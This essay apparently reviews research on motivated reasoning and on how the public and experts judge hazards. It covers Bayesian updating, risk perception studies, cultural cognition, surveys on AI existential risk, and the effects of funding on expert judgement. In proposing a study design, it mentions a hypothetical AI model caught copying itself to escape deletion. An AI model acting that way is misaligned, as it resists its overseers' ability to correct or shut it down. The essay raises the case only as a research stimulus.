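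| | Credence before | Odds before | Odds after | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 3 to 999 | about 0.3% |
| Concerned person | 25% | 1 to 3 | 3 to 3 | 50% |

Neither has made a mistake. Both tripled their odds after reading the report, so the concerned person's odds are still 333 times the sceptic's. But the gap between their probabilities grew from about 25 percentage points to about 50, and an observer might conclude that the sceptic had ignored the evidence while the concerned person had accepted it uncritically. The sceptic would need five or six independent reports of this strength to reach the probability the concerned person started with.

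Perfect reasoners can also move in opposite directions on the same evidence. Suppose two people who both follow Bayes' rule put the chance of a catastrophe at 20%, and then an AI company announces that its newest model has passed every safety test. One of them trusts the company and thinks the announcement is half as probable if the danger is real as if it is not. Her odds fall from 1 to 4 to 1 to 8, and her credence drops to about 11%. The other thinks companies publish reassurance mainly when they have something to hide, so he considers the announcement twice as probable if the danger is real. His odds rise to 1 to 2, and his credence to about 33%.

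A wish might have produced the sceptic's low prior or the second reader's distrust of companies, but their reaction to the new evidence doesn't show that it did. Years of continued disagreement wouldn't show it either, because people with different enough priors, or different views about whom to trust, can take in a great deal of shared evidence without coming to agree.

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about the standard for good reasoning. Some think it rational to examine an unwelcome argument more critically, since a person with good grounds for her view has reason to expect a flaw in arguments against it. Others think people should scrutinize evidence equally, whatever it supports. Hutmacher and colleagues point out that the first position depends on how the person came by her view. If she chose her sources because they pleased her, she can't use what she learned from them as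 a neutral basis for judging other arguments. Experiments can't settle which standard is right, so researchers have to state which one they are using before they call anyone biased.

### Numeracy and the problem of priors

The best-known experiment on whether intelligence protects people from motivated reasoning comes from Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. They gave people a table of results and asked what it showed. People had to compare proportions to get the right answer, because the raw counts suggested the wrong one. Suppose 150 of the 200 people who used a skin cream got better, and so did 45 of the 50 who didn't use it. Far more people recovered with the cream than without it, but their recovery rate was lower, at 75% against 90%.

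Kahan and colleagues asked people to interpret a table of data. When the table was about a skin treatment, people who were good with numbers more often got it right. When the researchers presented the same data as results about a gun ban, answers became less accurate and split along political lines, and the split was widest among the most numerate. The researchers concluded that people who are good with numbers use the skill selectively, working through the proportions only when their first impression conflicts with their politics.

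This result is often cited to explain why clever people disagree, but it has not held up well. In a preregistered replication published in 2021, Emil Persson and colleagues could not clearly reproduce the finding that numeracy widens the political gap. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand reported no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans. *Sorting Fact from Fiction* (2026) reports mixed results from experiments on political news. Cognitive ability generally helped people judge stories correctly, even when the correct answer went against their own positions, but on some topics it made motivated answers more common. People showed more motivated reasoning on complex topics than on simple ones.

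Tappin and Rand, with Gordon Pennycook, had also criticised the usual design of such experiments in 2020. The experimenter can randomise whether a participant sees a table whose figures support gun control, but can't randomise whether the participant is a Democrat. Democrats and Republicans want different things to be true, but they also already believe different things. Somebody who is confident that gun bans don't reduce crime has a reason to check a table that seems to show they do, whatever they want to be true. The result would look the same whether wishes or prior beliefs caused it. This doesn't show that wishes have no effect, and the three critics did not claim that it did.

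According to Kunda, this objection nearly ended the field in the 1970s, when critics showed that prior beliefs could explain every supposed case of motivated reasoning. She accepted that many studies were open to it, including the one on the death penalty, and she had tried to avoid it in her own work. In 1987 she gave people an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who drank a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who drank little. Men showed no such difference, although they had presumably heard the same things about caffeine as women who drank similar amounts. The difference among women appeared only when the article described the risk as serious.

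A better solution is to assign the wish itself at random. In 1989, Klein and Kunda had people watch a man get a perfect score in a history quiz. Chance decided whether they expected to play with him or against him later, so the two groups had the same priors on average. Those who expected to play against him rated his ability lower, though still above average. They also thought that luck mattered more in the quiz and that the average student was better at it, which made his score less impressive.

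These experiments apply only partly to arguments about AI risk. The gun-control table has a correct answer that anyone can work out, but the main disagreements about AI risk are about causes and forecasts, for which there is no such table. Even if the original result were solid, it would apply mostly to small steps in the argument, such as how carefully a person reads the results of a safety test. The quiz experiment applies more broadly, because participants who couldn't deny the evidence changed their view of what it meant, and arguments about AI leave plenty of room for that. But the participants were judging a stranger's skill at trivia, and they had wanted a particular conclusion for only a few minutes.

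### Messages that carry no information

The economist Michael Thaler found a way to study the political wishes people already have, instead of assigning wishes to them. In *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler 2020), he asked people factual questions with numerical answers. For example, he told them that the US murder and manslaughter rate was 54 per million people in 2008, before Barack Obama took office, and asked what it was in 2016. Each person gave a guess they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the true answer was higher or lower than their guess. The message came from either a source that always told the truth or one that always lied, and they had to estimate the chance that it came from the truthful one.

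A perfect reasoner learns nothing about the source from this message. She has just said that the answer is as likely to be above her guess as below it. So, as far as she can tell, a truthful source had a 50% chance of sending "higher", and so did a lying one. The likelihood ratio is exactly 1. Thaler expressed the effect of a wish by adding a term to Bayes' rule:

log-odds after = log-odds before + log(likelihood ratio) + φ × (pull of the wish)

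Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which turns multiplying into adding. The number φ measures how susceptible a person is to motivated reasoning, and it is zero for a perfect reasoner. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the middle term vanishes, and any difference in how people treat the two messages must come from the last term. Differences in priors don't affect this comparison, because each message is relative to that person's own guess. The ordinary habit of clinging to a first opinion doesn't affect it either, since it would affect both messages equally.

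Thaler recruited participants online, and 987 passed his attention checks. Across nine political topics, participants who preferred one party rated messages that suited it 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't. The effect was statistically clear for eight of the nine topics individually, and it was larger for strong partisans. Their ratings of messages on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell between the two. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new participants and got the same main results.

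This is good evidence that motivated reasoning exists, and it gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose a person's trust in a message starts at 50%, and her wishes raise it to 54.5% if the message is welcome or lower it to 45.5% if it is unwelcome. Either way, she ends up with odds of about 1.2 to 1 in favour of the answer she wanted. Two people with opposite wishes would then differ by a factor of about 1.4 after one worthless message. The sceptic and the concerned person in the earlier example differ by a factor of 333. Starting from the same belief, two people would need about sixteen worthless messages, each with the same distorting effect, to end up that far apart. Nobody has shown that distortions accumulate this regularly, but people who follow the AI debate come across far more than sixteen arguments, so a small bias at each step could in principle produce a large disagreement.

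Thaler's participants also knew that they would see the correct answers at the end, which he intended as a check on self-deception. Nobody in the AI debate can look up the correct answers, so wishes may have more influence on what people believe, but it is also harder to tell what those wishes are. A Republican would probably like to hear that crime rose under Obama, but it is much less obvious what an AI safety researcher would like to hear about the chance of extinction.

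In *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020), Thaler found no sign that participants favoured good news. He used the same method with questions on matters such as how many children survive leukaemia and how happy other people are. Participants gave good news a 57.5% chance of being true and bad news 57.8%. With over 5,600 answers, he could rule out even an effect one third as large as the political one. The method still detected bias in the same study, where people gave 5.3 points more trust to news that suited their party and 8.5 points more to news that they had done well. These results are a reason to test the common assumption that everyone is inclined to believe good news, which lies behind the claim that sceptics of AI risk deny it for comfort. In a separate survey, most people expected good news to make others happier but did not expect it to distort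 their judgement.

So we can't assume that people will bend the evidence to keep a belief just because it is pleasant. This weakens the claim that people are sceptical about AI risk because scepticism is comforting, at least where the catastrophe feels like something that would happen to other people. But Thaler's questions were about strangers, whereas an existential catastrophe would happen to the believer too.

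Money on its own may also be a weaker motive than critics suppose. *Belief updating* tested whether people respond more to good news than to bad when only money is at stake. They did not, and on average they revised their beliefs much as they should under Bayes' rule. This is some evidence against the idea that owning shares in an AI company is enough to blind a person to risk. But a salary usually comes with colleagues, a reputation and a sense of purpose, which were absent from the experiment.

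### The threat of an electric shock

Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) studied fear for oneself in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*. In their first experiment, sixty people in Amsterdam sat with one wrist wired to a machine that could give them a mild but unpleasant electric shock. A striped pattern flashed on a screen for about a seventh of a second, and they had to say whether it leaned left or right. They knew in advance which direction meant a one-in-three chance of a shock within the next eight seconds. Their answer did not affect that chance, so the best policy was to report what they had seen.

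Participants recognised harmless patterns 72.3% of the time and dangerous ones 68.6% of the time. The direction that meant danger changed during the session, so a general tendency to see patterns as leaning left can't explain the difference. The difference came mostly from the patterns that were hardest to make out, where it was about eight percentage points. Raising the prize for a good answer from €1 to €20 had no significant effect.

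Three further experiments replaced the shock with a loss of money and found gaps of about 4 to 17 points. When the researchers presented the money as a possible gain instead, the wishful thinking disappeared and people became slightly pessimistic. This may explain why earlier experiments with prizes had produced mixed results. Higher rewards for accuracy helped in only one task, judging whether a screen showed more red or blue dots. People could do better at this task by looking for longer, and the rewards reduced wishful thinking in those who made the effort.

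Of these experiments, this one bears most closely on the suggestion that people deny the danger from AI because it frightens them. Ambiguous evidence made the effect stronger, and the evidence about AI is ambiguous. But a shock that may come within eight seconds is very different from a catastrophe that may come within three years or thirty, and people can put the catastrophe out of their minds by thinking about something else. In the second experiment, raising the possible loss from 10 pence to £5 made people more anxious but didn't significantly increase their wishful thinking, so we can't assume that extinction causes the most wishful thinking because it is the greatest loss. Engelmann and colleagues warned that the sizes of their effects are unlikely to predict what happens in other settings.

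If fear affects beliefs about AI in this way, it should lower everyone's credence in a catastrophe. That would help to explain scepticism, but people who are concerned would have reached their view despite the effect, and their estimates might be too low as well. However, some participants were consistently pessimistic, and those who showed a lot of wishful thinking in one half of the trials tended to show it in the other half. So people with different temperaments could read the same frightening report and come away with different credences, some too low and some too high.

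### What a valid test needs

Anyone who wants to show that a wish affects beliefs about AI risk has to say beforehand what the wish is and in which direction it should change the belief. Otherwise any result can confirm the theory. If a concerned researcher raises her estimate of the risk, one can say she wanted attention, and if she lowers it, that she wanted comfort. The wish should also be measured separately from the belief. In a 2024 study by Celniker and Ditto that Hutmacher and colleagues describe, people first stated whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. They then judged the methods of an invented study of the policy, and only some of them knew its result. Both beliefs and wishes affected the judgements. Hutmacher and colleagues add that asking about the two separately may not fully separate them, since people may believe something because they want it,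 or want it because they believe it.

The test must also vary the wish while holding information and priors fixed. Researchers can assign the wish at random, as in the history quiz and the shock experiment, or make the evidence worthless by design, as Thaler did. They can't randomly assign people to spend ten years at OpenAI or at a charity that warns about extinction, but they could copy Thaler's method with facts about AI that have known answers, such as the share of AI researchers in the 2024 survey who gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similar disaster. If the concerned trusted the message "higher" more than the message "lower", and the sceptics did the opposite, motives would be affecting how both camps handle facts about AI. This still wouldn't show that motives had produced their views on how likely a catastrophe is.

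A test for motivated reasoning needs a definite account of how an unbiased person would respond. In Thaler's design, that person trusts both messages equally. With real evidence about AI, the right response is much less clear because it depends on the person's prior and on whom they trust. A researcher would need to ask about both and compare changes in odds instead of percentage points. Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, avoided part of this difficulty. They told one group a fact that bore on a moral or political judgement, and asked another group what they would think if the same fact were true. A similar study of AI could ask some sceptics how much they would change their minds if a model were caught copying itself to escape deletion, and tell others that this had happened. If the second group changed their minds much less than the first had predicted,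 the sceptics' priors could not easily explain the difference. The same test would work on people who are concerned about AI, using a reassuring result.

Finally, the effect has to be large enough to account for the disagreement, and it has to be present in the person suspected of motivated reasoning. A gap of a few points between two groups may be real and still explain very little of the difference between 0.1% and 25%. A group's average is also weak evidence about any one member. In the shock and money experiments, most participants leaned towards the comforting answer, but some leaned the other way, and it took dozens of trials on the same person to tell which way she leaned.

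## How the public forms beliefs about hazardous technologies

A woman may think a nuclear power station planned near her town is far more dangerous than her neighbour does, for any of several reasons. She may want to agree with her friends in an environmental group, which would be motivated reasoning. She may mind a rare disaster more than he does and prefer daily air pollution to that risk, which is a difference in values. Or she may have good reason to trust the company's engineers less, because she remembers that it hid a leak ten years ago and he never heard about it. The disagreement looks the same in each case, but only the first reason would justify calling her biased.

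Psychologists have studied public opinion on nuclear power and other hazards for decades, so there is much more evidence about those opinions than about opinions on AI. People's values or trust could explain much of that evidence about as well as their motives could.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked students, members of two civic groups and experts to rate thirty activities and technologies on nine characteristics, such as whether people choose to take the risk and whether they can control it. Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of all nine scales. People saw its risks as involuntary, delayed, unknown, uncontrollable, unfamiliar, catastrophic, dreaded and fatal. The average ratings of all four groups were similar. In later studies of this kind, dread has usually been the best predictor of how risky people think something is.

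The ratings don't show that the public judges by emotion. A woman who believes that reactors kill nobody in an ordinary year can still want stricter rules for reactors than for cars, for reasons that a count of deaths leaves out: drivers choose to drive, and one bad accident at a reactor could empty a whole region. Whether she thinks a risk is controllable also depends on how far she trusts the people in charge. A wish for comfort would incline her to think nuclear power safe. Researchers disagree about whether "dread" in these studies is a feeling or mostly a judgement that the consequences would be severe. If it is mostly a judgement, the finding amounts to little more than that people consider severe hazards risky.

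Extinction caused by AI would score about as badly on these characteristics as anything could, so we should expect many people to find it frightening once they think about it, whether its probability is one in two or one in a million.

### Liking a technology and judging its risk

Technologies with large risks usually have large benefits too, since a society would tend to ban one that was dangerous and useless. Yet the more beneficial people think a technology is, the less risky they tend to rate it. They rate vaccines high in benefit and low in risk, for example, and cigarettes the other way round. In 1994 Ali Alhakami and Slovic found that this pattern was linked to how much a person liked the technology. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that people judge both the risks and the benefits of a thing by their overall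 feeling about it, a shortcut they called the affect heuristic.

In the first of two tests, 54 Australian students, some of whom had only about five seconds per rating, rated the risks and benefits of 23 items. If people rely on feelings when they have little time to think, the hurried students should have shown a stronger tendency to rate riskier items as less beneficial. As predicted, the average correlation between the two ratings was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it.

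In the second experiment, a little over 200 students in Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each student's texts dealt only with risks or only with benefits. One group read that nuclear power has a good safety record and that federal regulators work at every plant. Their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale, and their average rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text mentioned no benefits. Many students did not follow this pattern. When a text changed a student's rating of the risk or benefit it described, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45% of the time and in the opposite direction 23% of the time.

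Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. It mostly held up:

| What the text said | Average change in the judgement it did not mention |
|---|---|
| Benefits are high | Risk fell by 0.62 points |
| Benefits are low | Risk fell by 0.14 points, where the theory predicted a rise |
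| Risks are high | Benefit fell by 1.01 points |
| Risks are low | Benefit rose by 0.74 points |

So information about benefits alone can change how risky people think a technology is, at least when the information is favourable. It is less clear that feelings cause the change, because neither team showed that the texts affected risk judgments through feelings. People asked how risky a technology is may subtract its benefits before answering. They may also take a favourable text as a sign that someone better informed approves of the technology, and trust that person's judgment.

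If feelings are the cause, the students were using a feeling as evidence. That may be a mistake, but people can make it without wanting a particular conclusion, so it is not motivated reasoning in the usual sense. The students had no obvious reason to want food preservatives to be safe.

The experiments did not cover AI, where the mistake could matter a lot. Someone who reads that AI may cure cancer might lower her estimate of the chance that it kills everyone. But an AI able to cure cancer would, if anything, be more capable of doing harm, and much of the case for concern depends on this.

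### Worldviews and nanotechnology

Cultural cognition is the tendency to form factual beliefs about risks that fit one's values about how society should be organised. Researchers usually measure those values on two scales. One runs from hierarchical to egalitarian, and the other from individualist (people should look after themselves) to communitarian (society should look after them). The theory predicts that hierarchical individualists will play down the dangers of industry, because admitting them would justify restrictions on business. It also predicts that egalitarian communitarians, who already blame business for inequality, will readily believe in those dangers.

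Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, offered a good test because few people had an opinion about it yet. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, surveyed 1,862 Americans in December 2006, and over 80% had heard little or nothing about it. About 1,500 of them read only a two-sentence definition. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph on possible benefits, such as lighter products and new treatments for disease, and one on possible risks, such as particles that are harmful to breathe and invisible spying devices. Everyone then rated whether the benefits or the risks would be greater on a four-point scale, with higher numbers meaning more benefit.

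| | Definition only | With balanced information |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |

*Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009) reports that the two groups did not differ significantly when they had read only a definition of the technology, but moved apart when they had read extra paragraphs about it. Participants were assigned the extra paragraphs at random, so the paragraphs probably caused the split. The split was small, with each group moving by 0.16 on a scale whose ends are three points apart. The study also used one-tailed tests, which make it easier for a result in the expected direction to count as significant. The paper suggested that nanotechnology could become as divisive as nuclear power, but later national survey data showed little political or religious division over it.

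The split could also arise without motivated reasoning. Participants were asked whether the benefits would outweigh the risks, which requires comparing the value of better sports equipment with the harm of losing privacy. People with different values should answer differently even if they agree on every fact. Differences in trust could have the same effect. Participants read that research on the risks was inconclusive, which would worry someone who thinks companies tend to hide the harm they do more than someone who thinks companies mostly behave well. The experiment can't separate these explanations from a wish to protect business or to blame it, partly because the researchers couldn't randomise worldviews, just as the numeracy researchers couldn't randomise party loyalty.

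The survey's most useful lesson for the AI debate may be that people's existing attitudes affect which technologies they learn about. Among people given only a definition of nanotechnology, 81% of those already familiar with it expected more benefit than risk, against 47% of the rest. Pollsters had concluded from such figures that people come to like nanotechnology as they learn about it. Dan Kahan, who led the research, said in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008) that the polls had been "confusing cause with effect". The people who were familiar with nanotechnology also worried less about private gun ownership, mad cow disease, genetically modified food and pornography, which learning about nanotechnology can't explain. More probably, people who are relaxed about risk and keen on technology hear about new inventions first.

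Both camps in the AI dispute sometimes say that people who really understand the subject agree with them. To support that, they would need to show that people changed their minds as they learned, not just that well-informed people share their view.

### Climate change and science literacy

If people disagree about climate change because some of them don't understand the science, those who do understand it should disagree less. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) tested this in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*. A representative sample of 1,540 Americans rated the risk of climate change from 0 to 10, answered questions on basic science, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses, and solved numerical word problems.

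Worldview made a very large difference to how people rated the risk of climate change. Egalitarian communitarians gave it an average of 7.4, and hierarchical individualists gave it 3.15. People who scored higher on tests of science and numeracy were slightly less worried overall, but higher scores went with slightly more concern among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less among hierarchical individualists (−0.12). The gap was therefore widest among the highest scorers, and the researchers found the same for nuclear power.

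Those correlations are tiny, though people often cite this study as proof that knowledge makes people more biased. A correlation of −0.12 means that test scores account for one to two percent of the variation in concern within that group. Nearly all of the four-point gap was there regardless of how much science people knew. The study is much better evidence that science literacy doesn't remove the disagreement than that it makes it worse.

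In *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres objected that researchers had drawn general conclusions from a few unusually political topics. They asked two samples of Americans, 691 and 1,018 people, about 17 scientific claims that the public believes to be politically divisive. Republicans and Democrats answered most of them very similarly, and basic science knowledge was the most consistent predictor of accepting the science. In two further experiments, the researchers told people to evaluate arguments about climate change as partisans. If the best reasoners were using their skill to defend their side, this should have driven them further apart, but it didn't. Other researchers have found the same widening gap among the science literate that Kahan and colleagues found, but little sign that literacy causes it by strengthening motivated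 reasoning.

Values explain less of the disagreement about climate change than of the disagreement about nanotechnology. They can explain why two people disagree about a carbon tax, but the survey question was how much risk climate change poses to health, safety or prosperity, which is closer to a question of fact. Trust explains more. Someone who follows science closely also follows commentators closely, and if the ones she trusts are doubtful, she will have read more doubtful articles than a neighbour who ignores the subject. This explanation doesn't require anyone to want climate change to be harmless, except perhaps some of the commentators.

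### Is cultural cognition a bias?

Kahan and colleagues thought that the people in their climate study were behaving sensibly as individuals. One person's opinion has no effect on the climate, but it can lose him his friends. They gave the example of a hierarchical individualist who works at an oil refinery in Oklahoma City and whose colleagues might shun him if he said he was anxious about climate change. An English professor in Boston might be shunned too if he called the scientific consensus a hoax. Each of them therefore benefits from believing what his colleagues believe, but everyone is worse off when a whole society forms its beliefs this way.

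This makes the belief useful to the person who holds it without making it well founded. If the refinery worker would have dismissed climate change whatever the evidence, he is biased, even though it is sensible for him to fit in.

A stronger defence is that people reasonably trust those who share their values. Hardly anyone can check a climate model, so nearly everyone has to take somebody's word, and it is easier to tell whether someone is honest when you understand what they care about. On this view, worldviews divide people by leading them to different sources, not by making them want different conclusions to be true. The weakness is that someone can share your values and know nothing about the atmosphere. People who choose experts this way may end up badly misinformed, though because they were misled rather than because they didn't want to know.

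In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*, Kahan proposed to define politically motivated reasoning by comparison with a simple Bayesian model. In that model, a worldview can affect someone's prior, or give her grounds to trust one source over another, without biasing her. She is biased if she gives a finding more weight just because it suits her side. Opinion surveys can't show this, but Thaler's experiment with messages that carried no information could, and he found politically motivated reasoning on topics including climate change. Motives therefore play some part in the climate dispute, but the effect he measured is small enough that values and honest trust could still explain much of the disagreement.

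### The public and AI risk

People concerned about AI risk hope that others will come to share their view when they hear the arguments. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, tested this hope at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes on the case that advanced AI threatens human extinction, the subject of his book with Yudkowsky. He then discussed objections for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and took questions from the audience. Of the roughly 180 people there, 89 completed a survey both before and after the event, estimating the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity if companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

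The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median went from the 40–60% bracket to the 60–80% bracket, which sounds more dramatic, but 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer at all. Of those who did, 29 went up and 6 went down. How people responded depended heavily on how much they had already heard about the subject:

| Heard or read before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
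|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

A careful reasoner would show much the same pattern, because an argument is evidence the first time she hears it and hearing it again should change little. The fall among the self-described experts comes from two people, so it means almost nothing. Newcomers also moved towards the more frightening answer, which we would not expect if people simply believed what comforts them.

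But a good speaker can also persuade newcomers with a bad argument. Everyone in the survey heard the same talk, so there was no comparison group, and the man who gave the talk co-wrote the study. Although the survey was anonymous, some people may have raised their answers out of politeness or because the room seemed to agree. Respondents also became more confident, by 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs, but people swayed by a speaker's confidence would also feel surer. A survey some months later would help show whether the change lasted.

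The audience was also far from typical. Before the talk, its median estimate was about 50%. The median among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 was 5%, though their question did not assume that companies would be unimpeded. In the audience, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a national poll of 1,001 American voters in July 2023, 70% agreed with the same statement, as did about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. People who already worried about AI were evidently much more likely to come.

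People in this audience who had read a great deal about AI risk arrived with much the same estimates of it as people who had read a little, and academics did not differ significantly from everyone else. This is slight evidence against two popular ideas, that knowing the arguments makes people worried and that ignorance does. The evidence is only slight because a well-read person who found the arguments silly would probably not have attended.

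The balanced paragraphs about nanotechnology pushed readers in opposite directions, whereas none of the 15 people who had heard only a little about AI risk lowered their estimates. If AI risk divided people by worldview, as climate change does, one might expect some of them to have lowered their estimates. But people who choose to attend a book talk at Harvard may include few hierarchical individualists, and the survey did not ask about politics or worldview.

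The national poll puts a limit on how divided American voters could have been in 2023. If the two parties were of equal size and everyone in one party agreed with the statement, 40% of the other party must have agreed too. Concern therefore can't have been confined to one party, although a gap between 100% and 40% would still be large. The poll doesn't show a split like the one over climate change, but it doesn't rule one out.

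The theory of cultural cognition does not clearly predict a political divide over AI risk. Egalitarian communitarians ought to welcome the idea that a powerful industry is building something deadly, but they could just as easily suspect, as *Nature*'s editors did, that talk of all-powerful machines is advertising for that industry. Individualists who dislike regulation have an obvious motive to dismiss the danger, unless they come to see AI as a tool that governments and large companies will use to control them. Which of these associations takes hold probably depends on what politicians and commentators on each side say about AI. To find out whether a divide has formed, researchers would have to ask people about both their politics and their estimate of the risk, and check whether the gap between political groups is wider among those who know most about AI.

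## How employers, funding and personal stakes affect experts' judgements of hazard

Most people rely on experts to judge how dangerous a reactor or a pesticide is, but experts' opinions often vary with who employs them. Researchers have found such differences among toxicologists, nuclear scientists and the people who ran the space shuttle. The causes of these differences are much harder to identify.

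### Toxicologists and animal tests

Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, in *Intuitive Toxicology*, summarise a survey they published in full in 1992. They questioned 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon, about chemicals, and found that toxicologists in industry considered chemicals more benign than their colleagues in universities and government did. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, in *Intuitive Toxicology II*, sent a similar questionnaire to all 490 members of the Canadian society in 1993, and 150 replied. Both surveys asked whether evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals makes it reasonably certain that it will cause cancer in humans. These are the shares who agreed:

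| | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | 48.9% | 52.7% |
| Canada | 42.1% | 58.3% | 56.4% |

The Canadian industry toxicologists trusted animal tests in general about as much as their colleagues elsewhere did. About 68% in industry and government, and 72% in universities, agreed that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's. When the question mentioned evidence of cancer, agreement was 26 points lower in industry but only 12 or 13 points lower elsewhere. This looks like uneven scrutiny, but each Canadian group had only 37 to 60 people, and chance alone could produce a 15-point gap between groups that small. The American gap is much larger and runs in the same direction.

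A toxicologist at a chemical company who says that a rat study proves little about people may be lying to please his employer, or deceiving himself because he would hate to think that the company's product gives people cancer. Or selection may explain his view, if he took the job partly because he had always thought that animal tests exaggerate danger. It is also possible that his work has taught him something about rats and people that university toxicologists don't know, in which case his opinion may be better than theirs.

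Lying seems the least likely explanation, since his employer would probably never see the questionnaire. Different knowledge has some support, because Slovic and colleagues found that industry toxicologists had more experience of working with humans and testing products, while academics worked more with animals and cells. Animal tests can also mislead. Saccharin caused bladder tumours in rats, but scientists later concluded that it did so by a process that doesn't occur in people. Slovic and colleagues said they couldn't separate the effect of employer from that of experience. Neil and colleagues had called the American pattern an "affiliation bias", but the evidence doesn't establish that it is a bias.

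Toxicologists disagree so much that all four explanations could each explain some of it. The Canadian toxicologists also read the results of four animal studies of a real chemical, called only "Chemical B", and rated how strongly each study suggested that it causes cancer. Only eight gave the same four answers as the majority of the official expert panel. Women were more likely than men to see strong evidence of cancer, and so were people who thought nuclear power dangerous, though neither trait has any bearing on the results in the rats. Paul Slovic's review *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* concludes more generally that values influence scientists' views of risk most when they are working at the limits of their expertise.

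### Nuclear waste and low doses of radiation

Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and scientific expertise*, analysed a survey of 1,011 scientists and engineers. Life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Independently of field, scientists in universities and in state or local government saw more risk than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organisations or for private research laboratories.

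Profit can't explain why state and federal scientists disagreed, because taxpayers fund both. Perhaps they disagreed partly because the federal government had to find somewhere to put the waste and the states would have to live with it. That could have influenced scientists through loyalty, who applied for which job, or what each group learned at work.

The scientists lived in Colorado and New Mexico, which both have large nuclear facilities. In *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues asked other people there the same questions. Of the scientists, 25% thought that permanent storage of nuclear waste posed "extreme" or "a lot of" risk, compared with 35% of business association members, 56% of the general public and 69% of members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group. Sandia National Laboratories, which does research on nuclear weapons,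 paid for this work. Anyone who distrusts experts because of their funding has reason to be wary of these figures too, although a nuclear laboratory is unlikely to have hoped to find that scientists' views depend on their employers.

*From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards* (Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith, 2006) compared views on the effects of small doses of radiation among 872 scientists at four national laboratories and 865 members of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that campaigns on nuclear safety. All had at least a master's degree. Asked which theory was most likely to be correct, 70% of the laboratory scientists and 48% of the group's members chose the one in which radiation does minimal harm below some threshold. Selection probably explains much of this gap, since scientists who worry about radiation have an obvious reason to join such a group. Barke and colleagues thought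 that peer influence and the organisations' interests might also contribute.

They then asked which theory the government should assume when it sets safety standards. Leaving aside those who didn't know, 53% of the laboratory scientists and 50% of the campaigners chose a more cautious theory than the one they believed, and under 1% chose a less cautious one. So an expert who recommends strict limits may not think the danger is great. Similarly, people who call for strict rules on AI may think a catastrophe is quite unlikely.

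Political motives may also explain why some experts are worried. Rothman and Lichter (1987), in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, suggested that certain elite groups' worries about new technologies partly expressed a deeper criticism of American society. Later evidence on scientists is mixed. Jenkins-Smith and colleagues found that political ideology was an important predictor of how risky state legislators thought nuclear waste was, but not scientists. In the radiation survey, being liberal or conservative did not predict which scientists would recommend more caution than their own beliefs implied, but those with egalitarian values were more likely to recommend the most cautious standard.

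### When scientists worry more than the public

Having a stake in a technology does not always make experts less worried than the public about its risks. *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public* (Scheufele, Corley and colleagues, 2007) compared 363 of the most frequently cited nanotechnology researchers in the United States with 1,015 ordinary adults. The researchers expected greater benefits and worried less about lost privacy, terrorism, an arms race, lost jobs and self-replicating robots, but they worried significantly more about pollution and new health problems.

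Scheufele and colleagues thought that knowledge explained the exceptions. Scientists and officials had been arguing for some time about how little research there was on the safety of nanomaterials, and the news media had barely covered it. A cynic could attribute the scientists' concern to the research grants that fears of toxic particles bring in, but would presumably also have blamed grants if the scientists had been calm.

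### Who pays for a drug trial

The best evidence that funding affects findings comes from medicine, where companies and independent researchers often test the same product. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues published a review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. It covered 75 papers comparing manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Their conclusions also agreed less often with their results. The figures on side effects were too uncertain to show a difference.

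The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on the usual quality checks, and better at concealing from patients and doctors who was getting which treatment. One innocent explanation for their favourable results is that companies pay for large trials mainly when they already have good reason to think a drug works.

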